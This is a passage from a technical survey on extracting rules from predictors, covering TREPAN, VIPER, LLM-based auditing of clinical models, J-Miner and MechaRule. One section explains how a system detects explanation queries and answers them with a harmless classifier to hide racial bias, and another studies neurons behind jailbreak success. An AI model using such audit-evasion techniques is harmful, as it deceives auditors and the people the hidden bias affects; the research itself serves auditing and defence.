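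The promoter result is odd because the tree agreed with the true labels (87.6%) more often than with the network it was meant to describe (85.7%). Each of the 468 DNA sequences in the dataset either is or is not a promoter, so the counts below can be calculated from the percentages. The tree and the network disagreed on about 67 sequences, of which the network was right on about 40 and the tree on about 27. The network made about 44 errors in total, so the tree reproduced fewer than half of them.

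Craven and Shavlik report fidelity only for TREPAN, so it is hard to tell how much the queries contributed. On three of the four datasets, a C4.5 tree might have agreed with the network nearly as often just by learning the same task, and its accuracy doesn't rule out a higher fidelity than TREPAN's. On heart disease, it could not have agreed nearly as often, because its accuracy differs from the network's by 13.5 points. The two must therefore disagree on at least 13.5% of cases, which limits C4.5's fidelity to 86.5%.

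### How the rule language limits agreement

If the form of the rules can't express a predictor's decision boundary, the rules will disagree with the predictor on some inputs, however many queries are made. For example, a predictor might take two inputs, x and y, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and approve whenever x + y is more than 1. Its decision boundary is a diagonal across the unit square. Rules that test one input at a time have boundaries made only of horizontal and vertical lines, so they can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

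Divide the square into k columns of equal width, and give each column its own threshold on y. The boundary drops by 1/k across a column, so the best threshold is its height at the column's midpoint. This leaves two small triangles where the rules and the predictor disagree, one on each side of the midpoint. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/(2k) at a right angle, and so an area of 1/(8k²). With two triangles in each of k columns, the total disagreement is

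2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k)

A tree needs 25 columns to reduce the disagreement to 1%, and 250 to reduce it to 0.1%. A tree with k columns needs k − 1 splits on x and k splits on y, so a limit of 15 internal nodes allows at most eight columns, which gives a disagreement of about 3%. The single rule "if x + y is more than 1, approve" matches the predictor exactly.

The problem gets much worse with more inputs. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves a general version for rules that divide each of d inputs into B intervals. For a slanted flat boundary and evenly spread inputs, the lowest possible disagreement shrinks as 1/B, while the number of grid cells that the boundary crosses grows as B^(d−1). Halving the disagreement with eight inputs therefore requires about 2⁷, or 128, times as many boundary cells. A numerical check with two, three and four inputs gave rates close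 to those predicted.

Real predictors rarely have such tidy boundaries, but they show the same trade-off between size and fidelity. Ramon and colleagues extracted trees of depth one to five from classifiers trained on text and on records of people's behaviour, such as the Facebook pages they had liked. Fidelity generally rose with depth, but on some datasets a very simple tree did almost as well as a deeper one.

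Ramon and colleagues got a larger improvement by using an algorithm to group related features and letting the rules refer to the groups. A rule about a single Facebook page, for example, covers very few people. With depth still limited to five, using groups raised fidelity by six percentage points on average over nine datasets. On data from the photo site Flickr, fidelity rose from 63% to 84%. The 63% was worse than it looks, since the F1 fidelity was below 1%, which means that the rules almost never gave the answer of interest. Using more groups tended to raise fidelity at first, but it made the rules less stable when the training data changed slightly. Ramon and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that people would understand the groups.

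Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, found an even larger effect with networks that control groups of drones. Trees that tested the 14 raw measurements matched the networks' actions 78.2% of the time. Trees that could test 50 features designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target, matched them 97.9% of the time but had about 1,800 internal nodes each. The verification software Farooq and Iqbal wanted to use can handle trees of that size, but they are too large for a person to read in full.

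### Queries that don't resemble real inputs

As with Burger's artificial inputs, many of TREPAN's queries may be impossible or very unusual, because it draws each input variable separately and ignores the relationships between them. The network still answers these queries, although nothing in its training taught it what the answers should be. TREPAN may then use part of its small budget of nodes on splits that capture patterns found only among impossible or very unusual applicants. Such queries can also lead to wrong estimates of reach and fidelity, and to wrong decisions to stop at a leaf.

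Including the real training examples, as TREPAN does, reduces the problem near the root of the tree but helps less further down, where few real examples remain and most of the evidence comes from queries.

The discussion so far assumes that the predictor's owner is honest. A dishonest owner can exploit the difference between queries and real cases. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how to do this against two popular methods for explaining single decisions. LIME and SHAP both alter an input many times, run the predictor on the altered copies and fit a small linear model to estimate how much each feature mattered.

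Slack and colleagues began with a discriminatory classifier, which for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, used only race. They then built a harmless classifier that relied on an irrelevant feature, and trained a random forest to tell real records from altered copies like those LIME and SHAP use as queries. The finished system runs this detector first, then returns the biased classifier's answer if the input looks real and the harmless classifier's answer if it looks like a query. Someone who studies the system with LIME or SHAP therefore mostly sees the harmless classifier.

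They built one version to fool LIME and another to fool SHAP.

| Dataset | LIME: sensitive feature displaced from first place | SHAP: sensitive feature displaced from first place | LIME version: same answer as biased classifier on real cases | SHAP version: same answer as biased classifier on real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
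| German credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The attack deceived LIME almost perfectly while the system kept discriminating in every real case. It was weaker against SHAP; on Communities and Crime, for instance, a quarter of real cases no longer got the biased answer. The attack on LIME worked well once the detector's F1 score passed about 0.8. The attack on SHAP began to work at about 0.45 but needed a very accurate detector to hide the bias completely. *SHLIME* (2025), a follow-up, reports that LIME's altered copies are still clearly distinguishable from real data.

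A detector like Slack and colleagues' could probably recognise many of TREPAN's queries, which have the same weakness, though their study did not attack a rule extractor. The extracted tree would then partly describe the harmless classifier. Its fidelity on further generated queries could still be excellent, and only a test on real cases would expose the problem. The bank could easily run that test, but an outside auditor may have no real applications and would then have to make queries realistic enough to pass for them.

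### Policies that act in sequence

A policy is a predictor that chooses an action at each step of a task, such as playing a game or steering a robot. Each action affects the next input, so the evaluation distribution depends on which policy chooses the actions. Rules may closely match a network on the inputs that result from the network's actions, but perform badly when the rules choose the actions.

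Suppose the rules choose a different action from the network on 1% of steps. The chance that they get through 200 steps without a disagreement is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. After a disagreement, the task may enter a state that the network would never have reached. The examples used to fit the rules contain nothing like that state, so further bad actions become more likely.

The usual remedy is DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. It puts the current rules in control, records the states they reach, and runs the network on those states to get the actions it would have taken. It adds these examples to the data, fits new rules and repeats. The new rules are therefore fitted to examples of how the network would recover from the earlier rules' mistakes.

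Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted this idea to decision trees in an algorithm called VIPER. They noticed that DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although many hardly matter. In the video game Pong, the paddle can move almost anywhere while the ball is far away, but a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses the point. VIPER weights each state by how much a mistake there could cost:

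weight = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum over all actions a

V(s) is the total future reward expected if the network stays in control from state s. Q(s, a) is the total expected if the policy takes action a once in state s and the network then takes over. VIPER samples states in proportion to this weight, fits a tree to them, and puts the tree in control to collect more states. It repeats these steps and keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

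On Pong, with seven measurements of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAgger needed one of 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459. Weighting by importance therefore made the trees much smaller without lowering the score.

Bastani and colleagues also constructed a task in which, of two policies, the one with higher fidelity to the network earns no reward. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor and has at most T steps. The network walks left, turns off just before the end and collects a reward of T. A policy that always walks left disagrees with the network only at the turn, about one step in T, but collects nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees with the network almost everywhere, but it collects a different reward that is smaller than T by less than one.

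A good score doesn't prove agreement either. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 trial games of a simplified version of Pong. Verification software then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree could miss the ball, though the original network did not fail from there. Bastani and colleagues fixed the fault by adding one node to the top of the tree.

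Harder control tasks still need large trees. In 2018, VIPER extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes for a simulated running robot called half-cheetah. The tree scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that trees with at most 1,024 leaves performed about as well as the networks on most tasks, but much worse on half-cheetah and on a walking robot. The size limit is probably the reason.

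Garrido-Merchán (2026) extracted ordered rule lists from networks that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Lists fitted only to the networks' own flights crashed at every level of detail, with average scores between −467 and −240, even though finer lists agreed more with the networks on held-out states. With DAgger, which adds data from states the rules themselves reach, the score rose from −201 for the coarsest lists to 155 for the finest, against 221 for the networks. The finest lists had about 300 rules and a fidelity of only about 78%. This task has eight inputs, so the staircase problem is probably part of the reason. On two simpler tasks, lists fitted with DAgger scored within about 2% of the networks.

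Garrido-Merchán also used a known identity to express what disagreements cost:

reward lost = 1/(1 − γ) × sum over states where they disagree of (how often the network visits the state) × (gain from taking the network's action there once)

Here γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and the gain is relative to letting the rules continue. If only the share of disagreements is known, one has to assume the largest possible gain at each of them. In a small game where an agent fetches a key and opens a door, with γ at 0.99 and about 5% disagreement, this worst-case bound on the difference in reward was 994. The actual difference was 0.07, in the rules' favour. Fidelity alone gives almost no useful guarantee about performance here, whereas the gain at each disagreement determines the difference exactly.

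Atari games show the same gap between fidelity and performance. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a simple formula for Ms. Pac-Man that matched the network 82.9% of the time but played badly, and a decision tree for Road Runner that matched only 54.7% of the time but outplayed its network. If good play is the only aim, imitation may be the wrong method. According to *SPOT* (2025), a small tree will imitate a policy poorly if the policy is too complex for it, and a promising alternative is to optimise the tree directly for reward. The resulting tree may be a good policy, but it doesn't describe the network.

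Current language-model agents have the same trouble with unfamiliar states. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) trained a small language model on a stronger model's examples of software tasks, and measured how far their word-by-word probabilities diverged in situations the small model had reached through its own actions. With only the stronger model's examples, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then gradually rose to about 0.126. With DAgger-style training, it stayed near 0.10. The small model is a network rather than a rule set, but the disagreement has the same cause.

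### A language model as the extractor

TREPAN's method for choosing queries is fixed in advance, whereas a language model that can write and run code can decide what to test next based on the results so far. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well this works on models for which they knew the right answers.

Liu and Yang used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train four kinds of predictor. Each kind predicted two outcomes from 25 clinical inputs, death within six months and death or dependency at six months, which gave eight clean models. They then made three flawed copies of each. One copy predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an implausible jump in risk at some value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. OpenAI's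 GPT-6 Astra examined each of the 32 models three times, without being told which were flawed. It could run code and query the model, but it couldn't see the model's weights or any patient records. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging before the first run, and a program applied them.

Each run had to produce a surrogate, an explicit formula for the model's log-odds. The formula could include linear terms, terms that start at a threshold, and products of two inputs. For comparison, Liu and Yang fitted a conventional 42-term formula, which they call the analyst's surrogate, to each model's outputs. They measured fidelity on the inputs of real patients from later in the trial.

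| Kind of model | R², GPT-6 Astra | R², analyst | Mean difference in log-odds, GPT-6 Astra | Mean difference in log-odds, analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

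Near a risk of 50%, the average difference of 0.269 for neural networks is about seven percentage points, which could matter to a patient. Access to the weights barely raised R² for the two clean neural networks, from 0.947 to 0.951.

GPT-6 Astra's formulas had higher fidelity than the analyst's but were also longer. Their median length was 128 terms, about three times the analyst's, and the longest had 347. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is more faithful at equal length. A 128-term formula is easy for a program to check but too long for a doctor to take in at a glance.

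In each run, GPT-6 Astra also had to list problems with the model. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%) and listed it first in 68 of those 69. The three misses were all on the same model, where the reversed risk factor had the smallest effect of any that Liu and Yang had reversed. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the evidence amounts to 24 independent tests, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate.

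The rest of the list was much less reliable. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check against the models, 655 (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail. The check used a model's average behaviour and, for jumps and subgroups, required an effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. After seeing the results, they examined what the failed reports described.

| Result for a checkable report | Number | Share |
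|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: present on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failures were therefore real features of the models, though usually small ones. Of the 412 smaller effects, 409 were jumps in the two kinds of tree-based model, whose outputs consist of steps by construction. Their median size was 0.15, and one in eight was below 0.05. Counting these effects as present is more lenient than the original rule, and with no lower limit, even negligible jumps count. By this standard, GPT-6 Astra mostly described the models correctly, but a long list of trivial steps is still a poor guide to what needs fixing. GPT-6 Astra also reported problems in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. The first problem listed passed the check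 in only six of those runs, and in 11 it was not in the model at all.

Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary script to search for the same flaws through queries. It found all 24, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The script is clearly the better tool for a known kind of flaw, but it had an advantage in this comparison. Liu and Yang knew which three kinds of flaw to look for, gave the script a list of established risk factors, and had it measure problems in the same way as the check. GPT-6 Astra had to supply the medical knowledge and the search strategy itself. But its prompt also named the three kinds of problem, and the planted flaws were large, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would find a subtle flaw of an unexpected kind.

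Finally, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean models that it considered unexpected. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A conventional statistical search produced a shorter list, of which 28% held. After Liu and Yang discarded the relationships that failed a test on the training data, 33% of those remaining from GPT-6 Astra's list held, compared with 30% from the conventional search. A model can contain patterns that came from noise in its training data, and a faithful description of the model will include them.

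## Extracting rules from a predictor's internal parts

Decompositional methods build rules from a predictor's weights, units or internal states, so they need more access than methods that only query it for outputs. Their rules can refer to what happens inside the predictor, which querying doesn't reveal, and this may tie them more closely to how it computes its outputs. People still need the rules to be short, and shortening them reduces their fidelity, as it does with TREPAN's trees.

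### Turning a hidden unit into a rule

Like the bank's neuron, a unit in a classic neural network takes a weighted sum of the signals on its incoming links and subtracts a threshold, called the bias (2 for the bank). It then squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^−(weighted sum − bias))

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) treat every activation as either 1 (true) or 0 (false). For each unit, they then find the combinations of true inputs that push the weighted sum over the bias. The output unit's rule refers to hidden units, whose rules refer to the units below them, and so on down to the inputs. The hidden units have readable names only because these networks began as translations of experts' rules. The method assumes that training has not changed what each unit stands for.

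The obvious approach is to search all subsets of a unit's links, but the number of subsets doubles with every added link. Towell and Shavlik's capped version of this search still produced about 300 rules for each of two DNA tasks. They noticed that many of these rules were variations on one m-of-n condition, and designed a method that looks for such conditions directly:

1. Group the links that have similar weights.
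2. Replace each weight with its group's average.
3. Drop any group that can't affect whether the unit is active, or that no training example needs.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases, using a steeper activation function.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the bias.
6. Simplify the rule to m-of-n form where possible.

*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier paper on the method by Towell and Shavlik, gives an example small enough to work by hand. Unit Z has a bias of 10.9 and seven inputs. The links from A, C and F have weights close to 6.1, and those from B, D, E and G close to 1.1. After averaging, the sums are as follows.

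| True inputs | Weighted sum | Activation | Sum above 10.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, D, E and G only | 4.4 | 0.00 | no |
| One of A, C, F | 6.1 | 0.01 | no |
| One of A, C, F, plus B, D, E and G | 10.5 | 0.40 | no |
| Two of A, C, F | 12.2 | 0.79 | yes |

The four light links never change the outcome. Combined with one heavy link, they fall just short of the bias, and two heavy links exceed it without them. Step 3 therefore drops the light links, and the rule becomes "if 2 of {A, C, F}, then Z". This rule gives the right true-or-false answer for all 128 combinations of inputs.

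### Where agreement is lost

Even this rule can cause a disagreement further up the network. When one heavy and all four light inputs are true, Z's activation is 0.40, which the rule treats as false. Suppose Z is the only input to another unit, with a weight of 6, and that unit has a bias of 2. The network computes 6 × 0.40 = 2.4, so the unit is active. Under the rules, Z contributes nothing, so the unit is inactive.

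In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer show that the size of a unit's weights can indicate this problem. They match each unit's weights to the nearest idealised m-of-n pattern, in which every link that counts has a weight of the same size, p. If p is small, the unit often produces intermediate activations, so the true-or-false assumption is unsafe for the units it feeds. On promoters, DNA sequences also used to test TREPAN, their method reduced the network to a single 5-of-n rule. The network was right on 94.2% of test cases and the rule on 87.6%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 6.6%.

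Dropping light links causes a different kind of error. If Z's bias were 10.3 instead of 10.9, one heavy link and all four light ones would activate it. Step 3 could still drop the light links if no such combination occurred in the training examples. The rule "2 of {A, C, F}" would then be wrong on 3 of the 128 combinations, and on a much larger share of real cases if B, D, E and G tend to be true together. Towell and Shavlik attribute most of their rules' errors to the cumulative effect of such light links.

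Errors can also accumulate from layer to layer. Suppose we test each unit's rule separately, using the network's own activations, rounded to true or false, as inputs. If every rule is right on a given case, the combined rules must match the network on that case, so their rate of disagreement with the network can't exceed the sum of the separate error rates. With 20 units whose rules are each wrong 1% of the time, that rate could reach 20%. It may be much lower, because a wrong hidden value doesn't always change the output.

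Towell and Shavlik measured the overall result on two tasks, recognising promoters and finding splice junctions (the points where a cell cuts unneeded stretches out of a gene).

| Task | Method | Fidelity, all training examples | Where the network was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | Subset search | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | m-of-n | 93% | 95% | 31% |
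| Promoters | Subset search | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | m-of-n | 99% | 98% | 10% |

(The last row can't be exactly right, since an average can't be higher than both of its parts.)

These are training examples, so fidelity on new cases may be lower. The networks made few mistakes on them, so the figures in the last column are rough. Still, they show that the m-of-n rules, like TREPAN's tree on the Cars data, did not reproduce the network's mistakes, even though the rules come from the network's own weights.

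This is probably because the method removes links that no training example needs and then retrains the biases, which pulls the rules towards the right answers. Towell and Shavlik regard this as a strength. On splice junctions, the rules were slightly more accurate than the network on test cases. On artificial problems with a known solution, the m-of-n rules usually recovered it from fewer examples than the network needed, because extraction had removed low-weight links that had picked up accidental patterns. But those patterns were part of the network's behaviour, so a faithful description would have kept them.

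Deep networks make the approach much harder. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, looked for m-of-n rules in image networks one layer at a time. They scored each rule by its error plus a complexity penalty based on its length when written with only "and" and "or". For one neuron in a first hidden layer, the most accurate rule was a 5-of-13 condition, which takes 6,435 terms in that form. A 3-of-4 condition takes only 12 terms but had 1.7 times the error of the 5-of-13 condition, and a single condition had about five times as much.

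In the inner layers, they often found no rule that was both simple and accurate enough. The final layer was much easier, and rules using as few as 3 of its 128 inputs often matched it more than 99% of the time. But those inputs are hidden neurons, so a 99% match at the last step is weak evidence of fidelity from image to answer. The rules are also hard to combine because each one sets its own thresholds for the neurons it mentions, so a neuron that feeds ten others may need ten different rules.

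Recent work on smaller networks still reports a gap between the networks and their extracted rules. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) describes a system that turns neural networks into logic programs. In one test, five networks were right on 95.1% to 96.3% of cases, and their rules on 92.6% to 94.0%. The paper treats these similar accuracies as a sign of high fidelity. For the network with 96.3% accuracy, whose rules had 94.0%, they show only that fidelity was between 90.3% and 97.7%.

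*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) goes further and calls the gap irreducible for any method that approximates a network with rules after training. That is a bit too strong, because the rule for unit Z was exact, and an unlimited subset search would reproduce any network whose units were strictly true or false. In practice, the gap comes from graded activations and the need for short rules.

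### Reading named variables from a language model

The internal states of a language model have no human-written labels, so in *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) translated them into words from the model's own vocabulary. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, separately for six binary classification tasks: spam in text messages, sentiment, formality, film reviews (IMDB), toxic comments and sarcastic headlines. They then froze each classifier and extracted rules from it.

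For each token (a word or part of one) in a message, every layer of the classifier computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. J-Miner interprets these hidden states with the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens uses 1,000 Wikipedia passages to estimate how a small change in a hidden state affects the final layer on average. Multiplying a hidden state by this estimate gives its approximate effect on the final layer, which the classifier's output weights convert into a score for every word in the vocabulary.

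J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring words for each token of the message in each of the last ten layers. It discards words that name the labels or come from the instructions, and pools the rest. Each remaining word becomes a variable, which is true for a message if the word is in that message's pool. A condition like "NOT cash" means only that "cash" is not in the pool.

The next step ranks the variables. J-Miner drops any that are true for fewer than 3% of messages and sorts the others by a gap:

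gap = |share of messages with the variable true when the classifier answers yes − the same share when it answers no|

Gao and colleagues prove that the best rule using a single variable has a fidelity of ½ + ½ × gap when the classifier's two answers count equally. The gap is the difference between how often the variable is true for one answer and how often it is true for the other. For example, if "cash" is true for 70% of the messages that the classifier calls spam and 10% of the others, the gap is 0.6 and the fidelity is 80%.

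J-Miner then fits two kinds of rule to the classifier's answers. The Boolean rules combine up to five conditions with "and" and "or". The weighted rules add up points for the variables that are true:

score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₆c₁₆

Each c is 1 if its variable is true and 0 otherwise, and the rule outputs yes if the score is above zero. For comparison, Gao and colleagues used the same procedure to build weighted rules from 16 words that occur in the text. They tested everything on 3,300 held-out messages.

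| Task | 16 literal words | One internal variable | Boolean rule, up to 5 conditions | 16 internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 92.3% | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Sentiment | 62.3% | 69.8% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Formality | 78.7% | 83.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | 69.8% | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 61.0% | 77.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 66.3% | 58.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |
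| Mean | 71.7% | 76.7% | 86.0% | 88.8% |

The classifiers give each answer about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50%. The mean fidelity of 88.8% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78, and a fidelity of 76.7% corresponds to only about 0.53. Mean fidelity rises to 91.3% with 64 variables, but few people would want to read such a long rule.

Fidelity depends heavily on how the internal variables are ranked. Sixteen internal variables in a random order typically reached about 68%, slightly less than 16 literal words. The results also held for other models. Across four of the tasks and six classifiers, including ones built on Gemma, Llama and Phi, fidelity ranged from 77.3% to 95.3% and was always at least 11.5 points higher than with the literal words. The advantage was much smaller on some tasks with more than two answers. On the hate-speech dataset HateXplain, the internal variables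 reached 66.0% and the literal words 65.3%.

Internal variables do so much better because they capture more than word matching. On average, when a variable was true, the message contained its name only 9.8% of the time, and rules refitted without those cases did almost as well, at 88.6%. The variables' names can mislead, however. In "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", for example, the variable "amazing" is true because the lens reads it at "soooo". The variables "bad" and "worse" outweigh it, so the weighted rule still reproduces the classifier's negative verdict.

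The comparison with a rule over literal words is also not quite even. That rule starts from raw text, whereas J-Miner's variables come from layers where the classifier has already done much of its computation. J-Miner's rule therefore explains how the variables lead to the classification, but not how the network derives them from the text.

Gao and colleagues have some evidence that the variables are not simply the verdict under other names. Using only layer 14, the first of the ten, the rules reached 83.0% to 89.0% on sentiment, film reviews and toxicity. At that layer, the state from which the classifier later produces its label agreed with the final verdict only 54.7% to 60.3% of the time. So the rules don't just repeat the finished label, although the states at the message's own words may already contain a rough overall judgement.

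The variables' names depend on the lens. A simpler lens gave slightly higher fidelity than the Jacobian lens over four tasks (90.8% against 89.9%), but only 24 of its 64 variables had complete English words as names, compared with 63 of 64 for the Jacobian lens. Gao and colleagues chose the Jacobian lens because its variables are easier to read. High fidelity is therefore little evidence that the classifier uses the concepts the names suggest.

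### Mistakes, deletions and a separate reader

A rule set can match a good classifier just by being good at the same task, so the classifier's mistakes are a more demanding test of fidelity. The six classifiers made 281 mistakes on the held-out messages. The 16-variable rules reproduced 186 of them (66.2%). The literal words reproduced 143 (50.9%), about what a coin toss would achieve. On the other 3,019 messages, which the classifiers got right, the 16-variable rules matched them 90.0% of the time.

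Gao and colleagues also refitted the weights to the true labels, keeping the same variables. Mean fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7%, and these rules still reproduced 179 of the 281 mistakes (63.7%). Rules with weights fitted to the classifier's answers reproduced only seven more. The advantage over literal words must come mostly from the variables, which are read from the classifier's states and seem to encode some of its errors. This is the clearest benefit of internal access in the study, but the rules still miss a third of the mistakes.

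Another experiment tested whether the rules identify words that matter to the classifier. For each message, Gao and colleagues took the variable that contributed most to the rule's score and deleted the words where the lens had detected it. The rule predicts which way the classifier's score should then move. As a control, they deleted the same number of random words. In one toxic comment, the lens detected "hate" at "dark" and "shameless", and deleting those two words changed the classifier's verdict to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" did not.

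| Task | Moved as predicted, targeted deletion | Moved as predicted, random deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 73.8% | 59.2% |
| Sentiment | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| Formality | 57.0% | 46.4% |
| Film reviews | 51.5% | 39.0% |
| Toxicity | 59.4% | 37.9% |
| Sarcasm | 68.4% | 61.7% |

Targeted deletion did better on every task, by 12.5 points on average, and the 95% confidence interval for each task's difference excludes zero. But the predictions were right only 61% of the time on average, which is modest for rules with a fidelity of 88.8%. About a third of the messages didn't qualify for the test, for instance because the deletion would have removed at least half of the words. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that deleting words can change several variables at once, so the test can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

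The rules can't run without the classifier, because they use its hidden states. To remove this dependence, Gao and colleagues trained a much smaller network, with 33 million parameters, to predict the 16 variables from the text, and fed its predictions into the same fixed rule. One version of the network was trained only on the true states of the variables, and a second was also trained on the classifier's probabilities.

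| Source of the variables | Mean fidelity to the classifier | Accuracy of the variables (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own states | 88.8% | exact |
| Reader trained on the variables only | 91.1% | 0.686 |
| Reader also trained on the classifier's probabilities | 93.3% | 0.655 |

The rule agreed with the classifier more often when it used the reader's guesses than when it used the classifier's real states. The second reader had the highest fidelity, although its variables were the least accurate. On average it got 4.2 of the 16 variables wrong, and it got all 16 right for only 17.1% of messages.

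The direction of the errors explains this. When the second reader's guesses changed the rule's score, they moved it towards the classifier's verdict 91.0% of the time. They corrected the rule's answer on 8.3% of messages and made it wrong on 3.9%, for a net gain of 4.4 points. The reader seems to have learned the verdict and to output variables that fit it. In the "soooo bad" example, the first reader missed "amazing" and switched on seven extra negative variables, which strengthened the correct verdict but made the stated reasons less accurate. The most extreme case is sarcasm, where the second reader raised fidelity from 75.0% to 89.3% even though the F1 for the variables was only 0.363.

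The arrangement still looks like an explanation, with 16 named variables and a visible rule. Anyone judging by fidelity alone would prefer the second reader, although it describes the classifier's internal states least accurately.

### Rules tied to individual neurons

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) describes MechaRule, a system that changes a model's internal states, which J-Miner only reads. MechaRule looks for neurons whose removal changes whether a language model succeeds at a task, then extracts a rule for when each removal has this effect. A "neuron" here is one number in the output that a layer's feedforward block adds to the model's running state. "Removing" it means replacing that number with its average value while the model writes its answer.

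MechaRule works in four stages:

1. It extracts rules that separate the model's successes from its failures. A language model suggests possible conditions, such as "the first operand is divisible by 3".
2. It selects a varied sample of prompts that do and don't satisfy these rules, and makes a shortlist of neurons.
3. It removes whole groups of neurons at once. If a group's removal changes too few outcomes, MechaRule discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and tests each part, until only single neurons remain.
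4. For each neuron that it finds, it extracts a rule that predicts on which prompts removing that neuron changes the outcome.

The cut-off in stage 3 is a change in 20% of outcomes, but MechaRule applies it to the upper end of a confidence interval, so a neuron can qualify with a lower observed rate. One neuron in Qwen2-7B qualified although removing it changed only 2% of outcomes in one group of prompts and 11% in the other.

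Sovrano and colleagues tested three fairly old open models on two main tasks. One was arithmetic with operands up to 299. The other used a benchmark of prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, where "success" means that the attack worked. They counted a neuron's rule as good if its Matthews correlation with the actual effect of removing the neuron was at least 0.70 on held-out prompts.

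| Task | Model | Success rate | Neurons found | With a good rule | Successes undone | Failures turned into successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 100% | 72.8% |
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 100% | 48.6% |
| Arithmetic | GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 100% | 11.7% |
| Safety bypass | Qwen2-7B | 9.6% | 120 | 49 | 97.6% | 28.7% |
| Safety bypass | Qwen2-1.5B | 6.6% | 199 | 81 | 100% | 32.5% |
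| Safety bypass | GPT-J-6B | 2.7% | 945 | 28 | 100% | 17.3% |

MechaRule found 1,749 neurons in total, 399 of which had a good rule. The figures near 100% are less impressive than they look, because a success counts as undone if removing any one of the neurons found would change it. In a model with hundreds of such neurons, that gives hundreds of chances to undo a success on each prompt. GPT-J also solved only 2% of the arithmetic problems before any neurons were removed.

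Sovrano and colleagues tested how much the stage 1 rules contributed. When they scrambled the outcomes before extracting these rules, the number of neurons with a good rule fell from 399 to 124. When they grouped prompts by the similarity of the model's internal states instead of by the stage 1 rules, the number was 342. Grouping prompts sensibly clearly helps, but using the rules works only modestly better than using the internal states alone.

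They also compared the group search with removing every shortlisted neuron one at a time, where that was feasible. The group search needed about 2% as many removals and found 129 of the 133 neurons with the strongest effects (97%), but only 791 of the 1,198 with any effect (66%). It found 79% of the neurons whose removal turns a success into a failure, but only 25 of the 226 (11%) whose removal does the reverse.

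The results also depend on how and when neurons are removed. For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, Sovrano and colleagues replaced each neuron's value with an observed value close to the average, instead of the average for its position. The number of neurons for which MechaRule could extract any rule fell from 135 to 50. On a language-inference task, they found no reliable neurons when they intervened only during the answer, and had to intervene while the model processed the prompt as well.

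Intervening provides direct evidence, which J-Miner's rules lack, that changing a particular internal part changes the model's behaviour. Sovrano and colleagues claim only that the neurons they identify are necessary under this kind of removal, not that they are sufficient to produce the behaviour or that no other set would work as well.

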